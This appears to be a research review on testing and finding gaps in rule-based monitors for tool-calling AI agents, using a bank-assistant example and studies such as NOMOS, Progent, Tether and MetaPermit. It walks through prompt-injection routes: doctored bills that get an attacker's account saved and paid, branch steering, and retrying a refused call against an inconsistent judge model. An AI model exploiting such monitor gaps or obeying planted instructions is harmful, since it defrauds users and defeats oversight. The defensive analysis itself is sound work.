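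Clause coverage counts a clause as covered even if its rule is wrong or guards too few tools. It also doesn't detect errors in the policy document itself. For example, one airline clause offers compensation for a delay to customers who complain "and want to change or cancel", but Choi and colleagues think the airline intends to compensate them whether or not they want to change or cancel. If so, a rule that encoded the clause perfectly would still not match the airline's intention.

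Rule coverage is the share of rules that the tests exercise. For a rule that refuses calls, a test should count only if the rule refuses a call in it. By that standard, the recordings that Yu and colleagues replayed were a rather weak test. In 250 airline conversations, 11 of the 16 rule-tool pairings refused at least one call. In 456 retail conversations, 12 of 24 did. The recordings provide no evidence that the other 12 retail pairings would refuse a call when they should.

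Rule coverage is the share of written rules that the tests trigger, so a missing rule does not lower it. A bank with one rule and one test that triggers it would score 100 per cent.

### A mutation score for the bank

Mutation testing measures how well the tests would notice a fault in the rules. Somebody deliberately damages the rules, one small change at a time, and runs the tests on each damaged version, called a mutant. The tests detect a mutant if at least one of them gives a different result. Some changes have no effect on behaviour, so no test could detect them, and the score leaves these equivalent mutants out:

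mutation score = mutants detected / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The idea is older than language-model agents. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) credits Martin and Xie with applying it to access-control policies written in XACML.

Suppose the bank has six tests:

1. Pay 100 to a saved payee: allow.
2. Pay 100 to an unlisted account: reject.
3. Pay 600 to a saved payee without confirmation: reject.
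4. Pay 600 to a saved payee with confirmation: allow.
5. Email account data to the account holder: allow.
6. Email account data to a stranger: reject.

The intact rules pass all six, and the tests exercise every rule, so rule coverage is 100 per cent. The bank then makes nine mutants:

| Damage to the rules | Detected by |
|---|---|
| Delete the payee rule | Test 2 |
| Delete the confirmation rule | Test 3 |
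| Delete the email rule | Test 6 |
| Raise the confirmation limit from 500 to 5,000 | Test 3 |
| Require confirmation at exactly 500 as well | No test |
| Accept a confirmation of some other payment | No test |
| Check only the first recipient of an email | No test |
| Exempt payments below 10 from the payee rule | No test |
| Replace "above 500" with "at least 500.01" | Equivalent, since amounts are in whole pence |

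The tests detect four of the eight mutants that matter, so the mutation score is 50 per cent. Each surviving mutant suggests a missing test, such as a payment of 5 to an unlisted account. Four more tests would raise the score to 100 per cent.

If the bank had only the three tests that expect "allow", the score would be zero, because none of the eight changes makes the monitor refuse any of those calls. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes the same weakness in tests of groups of agents. Tests of permitted tasks detect a relaxed restriction only if an agent happens to take a newly allowed action. One suite in that paper also tested forbidden actions and detected all 983 mutants in the comparison, but its score was perfect by construction, much as the bank's would be after it wrote a test for each survivor.

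Tests derived from the policy text have a related weakness, because they can miss permissions that the text never mentions. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a pipeline in which several language models turn written policies into access permissions. To test its verifier, the team introduced eight kinds of error into the permissions. At first the verifier could not detect added permissions, because it derived its tests from the policy's sentences, none of which mentioned them. The exemption for payments below 10 is a fault of this kind.

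Testing only single calls can miss faults that appear when several calls combine. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested a monitor on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several steps. When they removed the checks on combinations of calls from a version written in ordinary Python, that version wrongly allowed four of the multi-step scenarios but still judged all 12 single-call scenarios correctly.

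A high mutation score also depends on who chose the mutants. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) reports that 43 tests detected all five mutants of a runtime control layer, but adds that five mutants are too few to establish that the tests are adequate. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives a theorem that links a high mutation score to a low risk of missing real faults. It assumes that tests which catch simple faults, like those in the mutants, also catch complicated ones. That assumption is doubtful when the fault is a missing clause that nobody thought of, because mutants are made only by damaging existing rules. Even with a score of 100 per cent, the bank's tests would not reveal that the assistant can save the attacker's account and then pay it.

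Mutation testing takes more work when the policy is in a prompt. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) deletes or inverts a clause of an airline agent's policy, and counts the mutant as detected only if the pass rate falls by more than 10 percentage points and a 95 per cent interval for the drop excludes zero. With a deterministic monitor, a single changed verdict is enough to detect a mutant.

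### Violations that a monitor lets through

Another way to look for missing rules is to write the policy as code a second time and use that version to score what the agent did. The hand-written reference rules with which Yu and colleagues scored τ²-bench are such a version, and they cover 16 clauses of the airline policy and 11 of the retail policy. The counts with and without the NOMOS monitor were:

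| Domain | Monitor | State-changing calls | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | None | 353 | 234 | 66.3% |
| Airline | NOMOS | 116 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Retail | None | 611 | 188 | 30.8% |
| Retail | NOMOS | 582 | 40 | 6.9% |

The monitor refused 226 attempts by the airline agent, which made only a third as many changes as it did without the monitor, so comparing violation rates per call is not enough. Violations per conversation fell even more, from 234 in 250 conversations to 3. In retail, the number of changes stayed about the same, so the agent's lower violation rate did not come from making fewer changes.

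When a deterministic monitor is in place, the model only proposes calls and the monitor decides which ones run. An executed violation therefore means that a rule is missing or too weak, or that another assumption behind the monitor has failed, whereas without a monitor it may only mean that the model didn't follow a rule it had read. Replaying the call through the rules shows whether they are at fault, because faulty rules will allow it. If the rules reject the call, the fault is elsewhere, perhaps in the recorded facts or the running program.

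Yu and colleagues trace all three airline violations to one clause about baggage charges. Their account of the 40 retail violations adds up:

| Violations | Clause | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Where refunds may go, and exchanging an item for itself | No rule for either clause |
| 5 | Look up the order first | No rule |
| 9 | Confirm before changing data | The rule does not guard the tool that changes a customer's address |
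| 4 | Confirm before changing data | An unguarded address change did not use up the customer's "yes", so a second change passed on it |
| 1 | Confirm before changing data | The rules refuse the call on replay, but the live monitor allowed it |

Of the 40 violations, 26 come from missing rules and 13 from a rule that guards too few tools. The remaining one does not come from a gap in the rules, and the paper lists it as an exception without explaining it. The confirmation clause accounts for 14 of the 40, even though any measure of clause coverage would count it as covered.

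Denying by default would probably not have prevented the bad refunds. A shop assistant needs the refund tool, so some rule would have to allow it, and whoever forgot to restrict the refund's destination in a deny rule could also forget to do so in an allow rule.

These failures also differ from a model's lapses. The monitor will allow a refund to the wrong card every time the agent proposes one, so the measured rate depends on how often the agent does so in the test conversations. An attacker who knew about the gap could exploit it at will. The operator can close it permanently by adding a rule.

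The reference rules are also incomplete. Yu and colleagues first encoded nine retail clauses and counted 19 violations with the monitor, a rate of 3.3 per cent. They then had another language model judge a sample of 160 calls from both domains, checked its objections against the transcripts, and found three calls that the reference had wrongly passed. Encoding the two clauses that these calls violated raised the count from 19 to 40, although the agent's behaviour had not changed. The judge also objected to 14 calls under clauses that the reference still omits. The rates of 2.6 and 6.9 per cent therefore cover only the encoded clauses, and the rates for the full documents are unknown.

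### Agreement with other people's labels

The bank could instead ask people who did not write the rules to label cases "allow" or "reject", then count how often the monitor's decisions match the labels. This measure is the closest to the fourth sense, because the labels can reflect what the owner wants and not just what the document contains. But it covers only the cases somebody thought to label, and the labels may be wrong.

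*ToolGuardian* shows why the labels should come from outside the team that wrote the rules. Its full rule set gave the correct decision in all 20 scenarios, but Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules. They therefore take the result as a sign that the program matches its specification, and say the rules should be viewed "not as a proof that the policy is complete". They recommend rule coverage tests, mutation tests and scenarios written by independent authors.

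Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, had a language model write logical formulas that judge a run after it ends. They compared the verdicts with those of AgentDojo's own checks, which other people had written:

| Verdict | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 95.2% | 97.3% | 91.6% |
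| User's task completed | 84.5% | 92.9% | 89.8% |

Precision is the share of the formulas' positive verdicts that AgentDojo's checks confirm, and recall is the share of AgentDojo's positives that the formulas also mark as positive. If a positive security verdict means that the attack succeeded, as the paper's definition of attack success suggests, the formulas missed about one successful attack in twelve. On task completion, the two disagreed mainly because AgentDojo often checks for particular words in the agent's answer, and because some formulas required one way of doing a task when others were acceptable. Fu and colleagues also found overly strict formulas in their own benchmark. After spot checks, they revised 128 of its 956 task-completion formulas, mostly for this reason.

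Each security formula describes the goal of one known attack, so both sets of verdicts would miss an unexpected kind of harm. Agreement of 95 per cent between them therefore does not mean that the formulas cover 95 per cent of what an owner would forbid.

A low agreement rate can be just as misleading. In the audit by Yu and colleagues, the reference rules and the judge agreed on only about half of the 160 calls, no better than chance. Of the 77 disagreements over encoded clauses, 30 were errors by the judge and 43 came from different readings of the text, mostly about whether one "yes" covers several changes. Three were real misses by the reference rules, and one remained unresolved. The three misses were the useful result, and finding them required reading the disagreements.

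Researchers can also disagree about what the owner wants. The retail policy lets a customer exchange an item for a different option of the same product. Yu and colleagues count an exchange for the identical item as a violation. Choi and colleagues treat it as a legitimate exception when the item is defective, because the expected outcome of a τ²-bench task with a broken chair is a successful exchange. Others might call that expected outcome a mistake in the benchmark. Some of the 21 violations in the largest group above may therefore be exchanges that the shop would allow, but only the shop could confirm this.

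### How likely the next attack is to find something new

Suppose the bank's red team makes 200 attacks and exposes nine kinds of gap. Four kinds turned up several times, and five turned up once each. The bank closes all nine and wants to know how many kinds the team has not found. That number is hard to estimate, since very rare kinds leave no trace in the results, but there is a simple estimate of the chance that one more attack of the same sort would have exposed a new kind:

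chance of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of kinds that exactly one attack exposed and n is the number of attacks. Here it is 5/200, or 2.5 per cent, about one attack in 40.

This works because, if the 200 attacks were put in random order, the last one would expose something new only if no other attack had exposed the same kind, which is true of exactly five of the 200. If all nine kinds had turned up more than once, the estimate would be zero. The estimate is rough when the counts are small, and treating the five as a random count gives a range of about 1 to 6 per cent.

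Alan Turing developed the Good–Turing estimate while breaking Enigma codes. Ecologists use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied it to fuzzing, treating each random test input as a sampled animal and each new kind of program behaviour as a new species.

If the red team has found no gaps, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate, which is too optimistic. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how to avoid this by counting kinds of behaviour instead of kinds of error. For the bank, these could be the different sequences of tool calls. An error would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of seeing any new kind is an upper estimate of the chance of an error. If more than three behaviours appeared only once, this estimate is looser than the 3/n bound for a clean run, but it also shows whether the attacks are still producing new kinds of behaviour.

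The estimate depends on what counts as a kind of attack. If the bank treated every wording of an injection as a separate kind, nearly all of them would appear once and the estimate would be close to 100 per cent. Yu and colleagues more usefully treat two attacks as the same kind if the calls that achieve their goals meet the same conditions in the monitor. AgentDojo's nine banking goals then form three kinds. But this grouping can only use conditions that the monitor already checks, so it might group a new gap with an old one.

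Böhme's model assumes that every test is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. That assumption suits a program that generates random workflows, like the one used to test Tether, but it fits human attackers poorly. An attacker who finds a gap may reuse it, which adds to n without adding to f₁ and lowers the estimate even though new kinds are no rarer. An attacker who keeps being refused will try something different, so the 201st attack does not come from the same distribution as the first 200. Counting kinds within AgentDojo's fixed list of attacks could not have predicted how well the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues would do. A low Good–Turing estimate may only mean that the red team has run out of ideas, though a high one is a good reason for the team to keep working.

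## Finding gaps in the rules

A mutation score or a Good–Turing estimate can indicate that a rule is missing, but not which one. To find it, the bank can start from a harm it can describe exactly, an earlier version of the rules, a list of what it could lose, or an attack that worked.

### Searching for a bad state

If the bank can describe a harm exactly, software can search for a sequence of calls that causes it. In Tether, the policy's author writes a query with three parts: the rules, a starting state and a condition that is true only in bad states. The rules pass if no sequence of actions of any length leads from the starting state to a bad one.

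The result is either a proof or a counterexample, which is a sequence of actions the rules allow that ends in a bad state. Sistla and colleagues have a language model draft one or the other, and Lean checks the draft. If the model finds neither within its search limit, the question stays open. An ordinary solver or a search through the reachable states could replace the model.

The bank assistant is small enough to work through by hand. Three sets describe its state:

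- Payees: the accounts on the customer's saved list.
- Approved: the accounts that the customer has approved in the bank's app. At the start, this is the same as Payees.
- Paid: the accounts that have received money through the assistant. At the start, this is empty.

The call `add_payee(x)` puts x into Payees, and `send_payment(x, amount)` puts x into Paid. The other two tools change none of the sets.

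One possible query defines a state as bad if Paid contains an account that is not in Payees. No sequence reaches such a state, because the bank's first rule allows payments only to saved payees and no tool removes a payee. The proof succeeds, but the bank learns almost nothing from it, because the condition just restates the rule.

A better condition describes the harm itself: Paid contains an account that is not in Approved. Let M be the attacker's account, and try the shortest sequences first:

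| Calls | Verdict under the three rules | Bad state? |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file(bill)` | Allow | No |
| `send_payment(M, 400)` | Reject, because M is not a payee | No |
| `add_payee(M)` | Allow, because no rule covers this tool | No, but M is now in Payees |
| `add_payee(M)`, then `send_payment(M, 400)` | Allow both | Yes |

The last row is a counterexample. Each call satisfies all three rules, and 400 is below the limit at which the second rule requires confirmation. In a real attack, the assistant would read the doctored bill first, but the search can skip that step because it lets the model propose anything.

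The bank therefore adds a fourth rule that allows an account to be saved as a payee only if the platform has recorded a confirmation for it. The two-call attack now fails at its first call. To rule out longer attacks, the bank can prove by induction that every account in Payees or Paid is also in Approved. This is true at the start. After that, `add_payee(x)` runs only if x is in Approved, and `send_payment(x, amount)` runs only if x is in Payees and therefore in Approved. No other call changes these sets, and a new approval only adds to Approved.

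The proof depends on the words "for that account". If the record showed only that the customer had approved some payee, the search would find another counterexample, in which the customer approves the landlord's new account and the model saves M instead.

A query checks only for the harm described in its condition. This one would not reveal that the assistant can make two payments of 300 without a confirmation, or that a convincing bill could lead the customer to approve the attacker's account in the app. Like any proof about the rules, it also cannot detect faults in the program that enforces them.

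A proof in Tether can start from one fixed state or cover every starting state that meets an assumption. The bank needs the second kind, because a proof that starts from one customer's list of payees covers only that customer.

### Comparing two versions of the rules

The bank can find some gaps by comparing the rules before and after a change, without describing any harm. Let A(P) be the set of calls that rules P allow. A new version P′ narrows P if A(P′) is contained in A(P). P′ is an expansion if it allows any call that P rejects, even if it also rejects calls that P allows.

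Nobody can check every possible call individually, so Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, turn the comparison into a logical formula for each tool. Progent is a monitor that allows a call if no "forbid" rule matches it and at least one "allow" rule does. Write Φ_P(v) for the statement that P allows the tool with arguments v. An SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, then searches for arguments v such that

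Φ_P′(v) is true and Φ_P(v) is false.

If no tool has arguments that the new version allows and the old one blocks, the update is a narrowing. Otherwise, the solver returns an example of such arguments. If the bank raised its confirmation limit from 500 to 5,000, the solver might return an unconfirmed payment of 600 to a saved payee. Adding the bank's fourth rule would count as a narrowing.

Progent needs this test because its rules change while the agent works. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent reads tool results. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes sending a summary on Slack, so the model proposes allowing more tools, an expansion that needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's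 Slack name, the model proposes restricting messages to that name, which narrows the rules and takes effect automatically. A later email contains an injection. If it causes the model to propose allowing `send_email`, the solver classifies the update as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals. In the AgentDojo experiments of Shi and colleagues, only 6 per cent of updates needed approval. But the guarantee protects users only if the approver sometimes refuses. In their main experiment, the approver accepted every expansion to simulate a careless user, and attack success across AgentDojo still fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. The solver's test blocked nothing in that experiment, so the improvement came from the generated rules.

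Amazon's Cedar language has similar tools. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says one of them compares two sets of rules and reports whether they are equivalent or one is more permissive, with no false positives. Cedar's symbolic compiler, which translates rules into formulas for a solver, can also check that a rule never causes an error and return a counterexample if one exists. This check would expose a "forbid" rule that Cedar ignores because it causes an error.

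The idea dates back to at least 2005, when Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues presented Margrave in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*. Margrave translates access rules written in XACML into decision diagrams and works out how two versions differ in effect. A later thesis, *Margrave*, describes a version that can list every consequence of a change. The slides *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis* give the tool's principle as "prefer examples to proofs". Examples suit a bank because a fraud manager who cannot write a formula can still judge whether a particular payment should go through.

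A comparison cannot reveal a gap that both versions share. If neither version has a rule for `add_payee`, the solver finds no difference. The bank can partly solve this by comparing its rules with a version that denies everything. The differences are then all the calls the rules allow, including "save any account as a payee, with no conditions". A person can read that list for four tools, but it would probably be too long to read for four hundred.

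Comparing single calls also misses their later effects. If an update newly allowed `add_payee`, the solver would report that call but not the payments it makes possible, because the payment rule would not have changed. *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) addresses this by analysing rules in an environment that changes over time. The bank can also rerun its bad-state queries after each update.

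### Working backwards from harms

The bank can't write a query for a harm until somebody has thought of it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that the aviation and car industries use, gives people a procedure for identifying harms. They look for dangerous interactions between parts that may each work correctly.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, apply it to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. In their example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to a colleague, although nobody has attacked it. The analysis would proceed as follows:

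1. List everyone the agent affects, here the user and the other people at each event.
2. List what they value and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss.
3. Find behaviour that could cause the loss, such as putting private details in an email.
4. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
5. Turn each requirement into a specification that software can check.

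The privacy requirement becomes a specification that event details must be hidden from people who are not attending, that anything derived from those details must be at least as private, and that no email may contain data its recipient is not allowed to see. Read strictly, this would also stop the agent from telling the colleague that there is a clash without the user's confirmation. Another specification requires an email to every attendee after each change to an event. A monitor cannot enforce this because it can only refuse calls.

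Doshi and colleagues tested the specifications on a model of the agent in Alloy, a tool that checks every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found a leak without the rules but none with them, and the rules still allowed harmless sequences such as rescheduling an event. A sequence longer than that limit could still cause a leak. The team had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

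STPA also has a standard list of four ways in which an action can be unsafe. Applied to `add_payee`, it gives:

| How the call can be unsafe | Example | What the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| It does not happen when it should | The customer asks to save the landlord's account and the assistant forgets | Nothing in the monitor |
| It happens when it should not | The account number comes from a doctored bill | Require a confirmation for that account |
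| It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The assistant saves the account and asks afterwards | Require the confirmation before the call |
| Its effect lasts too long or ends too soon | A payee saved for one bill stays on the list for years | Remove payees that the customer no longer uses |

The second row leads to the same missing rule as the query. The last row is new, because the query would never flag a payment to an account that the customer approved years ago. That account is still in Approved.

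The analysis can also cover the people and programs around the agent. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a safety-analysis tool that uses a language model, and includes the on-call engineer among the parts that can act wrongly. It derives a constraint for each hazard it found, including a model call that nobody logs and a report emailed despite unresolved validation errors. In the bank, the same approach would cover anyone who can edit the rules or the record of confirmations.

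STPA misses any loss that nobody lists, and it doesn't measure how many are missing. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) also describe it as time-consuming and challenging for engineers, and they offer free software that uses language models to do part of the work. They report high accuracy on existing analyses, which is encouraging for the routine steps but less relevant to losses that the original analysts never considered.

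### Tracing each successful attack to a cause

A red team may find harms that nobody had listed, but the bank can't work out what to fix from a count of successful attacks. Someone has to trace each one to its cause. If a replay shows that the rules are at fault, the bank can remove calls from the attack one at a time to find the shortest sequence that still causes the harm. It can then write the harm as a bad-state query and search for other ways to cause it.

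The red-team agent that Sistla and colleagues ran against Tether exposed faults in the tracing, such as missed hard links (second names for the same file). It was unlikely to reveal missing rules, because its goals concerned only files that the policy already protected. To find missing rules, a red team needs goals that come from people who know the business, such as the bank's fraud department, rather than from the existing rules.

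A comparison between Progent and NOMOS shows how much the causes add to the counts. Yu and colleagues, who built NOMOS, ran both systems on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with the same open-weight model as the agent and as the author of Progent's rules. Each system faced 288 attack cases:

| Defence | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
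| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, generated rules | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Progent let 16 attacks through. Nine came from a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill as it did last month, and three came from a task to pay the bill in the file `bill-december-2023.txt`. The other four came from refund tasks in which the agent has to find the recipient in the transaction history. None of these requests includes the recipient's account number. Progent derives its rules from the request, so its payment rule can't specify an account number and allows payments to the attacker. These payments need no expansion of the rules, so the solver's test does not help.

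NOMOS takes its rule from the policy document instead. Money may go only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history, however the user words the request. In the same tasks, the model tried to pay the attacker 37 times, and NOMOS blocked every attempt. But in the task with the bill file, the correct account number also appears only in the file, so NOMOS blocks the legitimate payment too. The zero in the table includes this task, which the model can't complete under NOMOS.

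The comparison favours NOMOS in some ways. NOMOS's developers ran it, and they could test only Progent's generated rules because the public code includes no hand-written ones. With hand-written rules, Progent's developers report no successful attacks on AgentDojo. Their figure of 1.0 per cent for generated rules covers all four of AgentDojo's environments and comes from a different model, GPT-4o, so part of the 5.6 per cent may be due to a weaker model writing the rules. With only 16 user tasks, the difference in how much work the two systems completed without an attack is not statistically significant. The explanation of the 16 failures is more useful than the ranking because it applies to any system that derives its rules from a request that doesn't name the recipient.

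Even with careful tracing, a red team finds only the gaps its attacks reach. It may also miss harm that can happen without an attacker, such as a refund to the wrong card.

### When the policy document is silent or ambiguous

Sometimes the rules match the policy document and the document is wrong. Palumbo and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee, which assumes that the policy expresses what the user intends. Choi and colleagues point out that enforcement systems in general rely on this assumption and will enforce a flawed specification as written.

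To study such flaws, they looked at τ²-bench tasks that four leading models consistently failed, and picked out those where the expected outcome contradicted the written policy. The flaws fall into three kinds:

- **Ambiguous scope.** The airline's policy says that travel insurance covers cancellation for health or weather reasons. The expected outcome treats these as examples, so other unforeseen reasons count as well.
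- **A missing exception.** One example is the retail clause on exchanges, which makes no exception for an item that arrived broken.
- **A false condition.** One example is the airline's clause on compensation for delays, which covers only customers who want to change or cancel.

The "true" policy is the benchmark's answer key, which may be mistaken. In all three examples, the document is too strict. This follows from the search method, because a clause that permits too much seldom makes an agent fail its task.

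Choi and colleagues then built PolicyBank, a memory in which a language model keeps notes on what the policy requires for each use of a tool. A developer runs the agent before deployment and comments on its failures, and the model revises the notes. The test used 21 variants of the flawed airline tasks, with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent:

| What the agent has to go on | Variants passed |
|---|---|
| The written policy only | 1% |
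| Notes based on "pass" or "fail" | 31% |
| Notes based on "pass" or "fail" and an explanation of what the agent should have done | 74% |
| A correction of the policy written by a person | 90% |

If the model receives only a "pass" or "fail", it has no information about which clause caused a failure. The agent also became inconsistent and rarely passed the same variant all three times.

The notes can also introduce gaps. After one comment, the model widened the insurance clause so far that the agent later granted a cancellation it should have refused. A comment on that failure led the model to distinguish unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. If nobody had objected, the wider reading would have stayed. A bank with a monitor should therefore treat such notes as suggestions for whoever maintains the policy document, and compare the new rules with the old before loading the new version.

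### Cost and the gaps that each method reveals

The table starts with the method that is probably cheapest for a bank whose rules are already in code. The order is a rough judgement, since costs depend on the system's size and the people available.

| Method | Main cost | Gaps it is best at revealing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing rule versions | Computer time, and someone to read the differences | Permissions that a change added by accident |
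| Bad-state query | A model of what the tools do, and an exact description of each harm | Harm from several calls that the rules allow one by one |
| Test runs with explanations | Someone who knows the business and can explain each failure | Clauses that are ambiguous or lack an exception |
| Hazard analysis | Long working sessions with people who know the business | Harms that no rule or query mentions |
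| Red team with causes traced | Skilled attackers, and an engineer to analyse each success | Harms that the bank's own people did not think of |

A short hazard analysis is a better starting point than the method that takes the least effort. If the bank has only its three original rules, it has no earlier version to compare them with, and a query's usefulness depends on the harm it describes. A hazard analysis, even one that covers only the four tools, would supply the condition that exposed `add_payee`. After that, the bank can repeat the comparison and the queries automatically whenever the rules change, and use the red team to look for gaps they miss.

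## Harm the rules permit and work they refuse

Adding rules cannot close every gap that a hazard analysis or a red team exposes. Sometimes a harmful call and a legitimate one use the same tool with the same kind of arguments and differ only in what the customer wanted. The bank must then either allow both, in which case the assistant will sometimes do harm without breaking a rule, or refuse both, which denies honest customers a service. A proof about the monitor does not limit the harm or the lost work, so the bank has to measure both.

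### Payments to the wrong payee

Suppose the customer once bought a bicycle from a stranger, so the seller's account is on the saved list. Months later the seller gets a doctored electricity bill into the customer's folder, and the assistant pays him 400. He is a saved payee, the amount is below 500, and no account data leaves by email, so the three original rules allow the payment. The fourth rule, which requires a recorded confirmation for each new payee, also allows it because the customer did approve that account.

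NOMOS has the same weakness, because it lets money go to any account in the transaction history. Yu and colleagues found that none of AgentDojo's banking attacks succeeded against it, but they counted 8 runs in 288 (2.8 per cent) in which a payment wrongly went to a payee already in that history. Few attackers will be in a given customer's history, so this is a smaller danger than allowing payments to any account. The bank could remove it by allowing payments only to payees named in the customer's request, but then requests like "pay the bill in my folder" would stop working.

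### Misleading text and chosen branches

Some attacks need no forbidden tool call. A line in the bill could lead the assistant to tell the customer that her account is frozen and that she must phone a certain number. The assistant has read one file, which the rules allow, and written an answer. The bank could label the answer as based on an outside document, but no rule can determine whether it is misleading.

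Such attacks are also hard to score. In AgentDojo's travel environment, one check searches the agent's output for particular words. Garby and colleagues describe a CaMeL run that failed this check because the agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint mostly from Huawei, audits six apparent attack successes against its own monitor and finds that the attacker's words appeared only in the model's private reasoning, where the model had identified and rejected the instruction.

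Untrusted text can also determine which of a plan's existing actions run. The bill cannot add a step to CaMeL's program. But if the customer says "pay the bill if it is overdue, otherwise just remind me", the program has a payment branch and a reminder branch, and whoever writes the bill decides which one runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It would breach noninterference, but they do not count it as a breach of control-flow integrity, the property that a run stays within a plan fixed by trusted inputs.

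The danger grows with the number of branches. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, one task asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool and used the file's contents to choose among them. With CaMeL's policy checks switched off, attacks succeeded in two such runs without adding anything to the plan, because it already contained the tool calls they needed.

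### What Tether's perfect score leaves out

Tether blocked all 344 attack runs in its main test. Of these, 199 came from MonitoringBenchHonest, a set of system-administration tasks, and 145 from LinuxArena, a set of software-engineering tasks. Sistla and colleagues included only runs they could replay and in which their model covers every action. They treat attacks that violate no data-flow rule as out of scope. One example is a malicious change to code in a file the agent may edit. Tether could not have blocked such attacks, so the perfect score partly results from how the scope was defined.

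The team also looked at runs outside this set and reports that 28.2 per cent in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 per cent in LinuxArena require a judgement about content, which no formal monitor can make. Tether's stricter policy, which forbids background processes and database connections, could intercept another 36.3 and 71.5 per cent respectively.

Sistla and colleagues give no counts, so it is unclear what these percentages are shares of. Their wording suggests the replayable runs left after they selected the main set. But the two figures add up to only 64.5 per cent for one benchmark and 93.6 per cent for the other, so they may be shares of all replayable runs, with the main set making up the rest. The paper does not separate attacks from harmless runs here, so nobody can calculate from these figures how many attacks Tether would miss overall. On either reading, runs that need a judgement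 about content are common.

The 344 figure may also make the rules look better than they are, because the team refined its policy by running successive drafts on benchmark traces and reports no separate test on runs set aside beforehand.

### The same leftovers in four systems

Garby and colleagues argue that the remaining harm is much the same across systems. Both successful attacks on their own agent relied on a doctored payment file. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of this kind, and CaMeL's designers place it outside their threat model. The other involved the quoted hotel reviews. The same check accounts for the only failure in 1,926 trials of TACIT, a defence built on the Scala programming language. It also accounts for one of the two injections that FIDES's designers exclude as outside the scope of their policies. FIDES is the label-based defence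 with a noninterference theorem.

Garby and colleagues conclude from this that the cases show a limit of information-flow defences in general. The argument is convincing for the file, because an honest file and a doctored one come from the same place and carry the same label, so a monitor that checks only labels must treat them alike. But the agreement between systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four used AgentDojo and so faced the same short list of attack goals. On a different benchmark, different attacks could get through.

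When Garby and colleagues applied a stricter rule that took away their agent's ability to endorse untrusted data, the attack using a doctored file no longer worked, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. It completed 30 of 48 instead of 36 with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus, and 26 instead of 31 with Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. Three of the sixteen banking tasks require the agent to act on what a file says, so the stricter rule makes them impossible.

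### A model as a second check

A language model can read the bill and judge whether a payment fits the request. Claude Code has a setting called Auto Mode in which a model reviews each proposed command. Sistla and colleagues tried it on the runs from Tether's main test:

| Monitor | Attack runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 91.6% | 9.7% |
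| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy as text | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run. But the comparison covers only runs that suit Tether. A bank would want a model for the remaining runs, where a rule has no basis for a decision, and the test did not measure how well Auto Mode handles those.

The MetaPermit monitor gives the model a narrower job. For each proposed call, a model answers five questions with fixed choices:

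- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the goal clear?
- Could the action cause irreversible harm or disclose private data?
- Does the tool serve the goal?
- Does the request justify the arguments?

An ordered list of ordinary rules then turns the answers into "allow" or "deny". In Ma and colleagues' example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob, but her transaction history contains a planted instruction to pay Eve. The model marks the arguments as unjustified because Alice never mentioned Eve, and a rule denies the payment. The agent receives the reason and pays Bob instead.

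The team tested the model directly by giving it 95 malicious calls, along with a text that revealed the rules and the answers that would get the calls through. The text changed some answers, most often the one about risk, but the rules allowed none of the calls. The true success rate for this one text could still be as high as 3.1 per cent, by the bound for a clean run. An attacker who revised the text after each refusal might succeed more often.

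Consistency is a more serious problem. Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 queries 20 times with identical inputs. All five answers stayed the same across the 20 runs for only 6 per cent of the queries. The final verdict stayed the same for 42 per cent, compared with 32 per cent when the same model simply answered "allow" or "deny". So for more than half of the queries, MetaPermit sometimes allowed and sometimes refused the same call. An attacker can exploit this by retrying a refused call, and an honest customer can't tell why a request that was allowed before is now refused.

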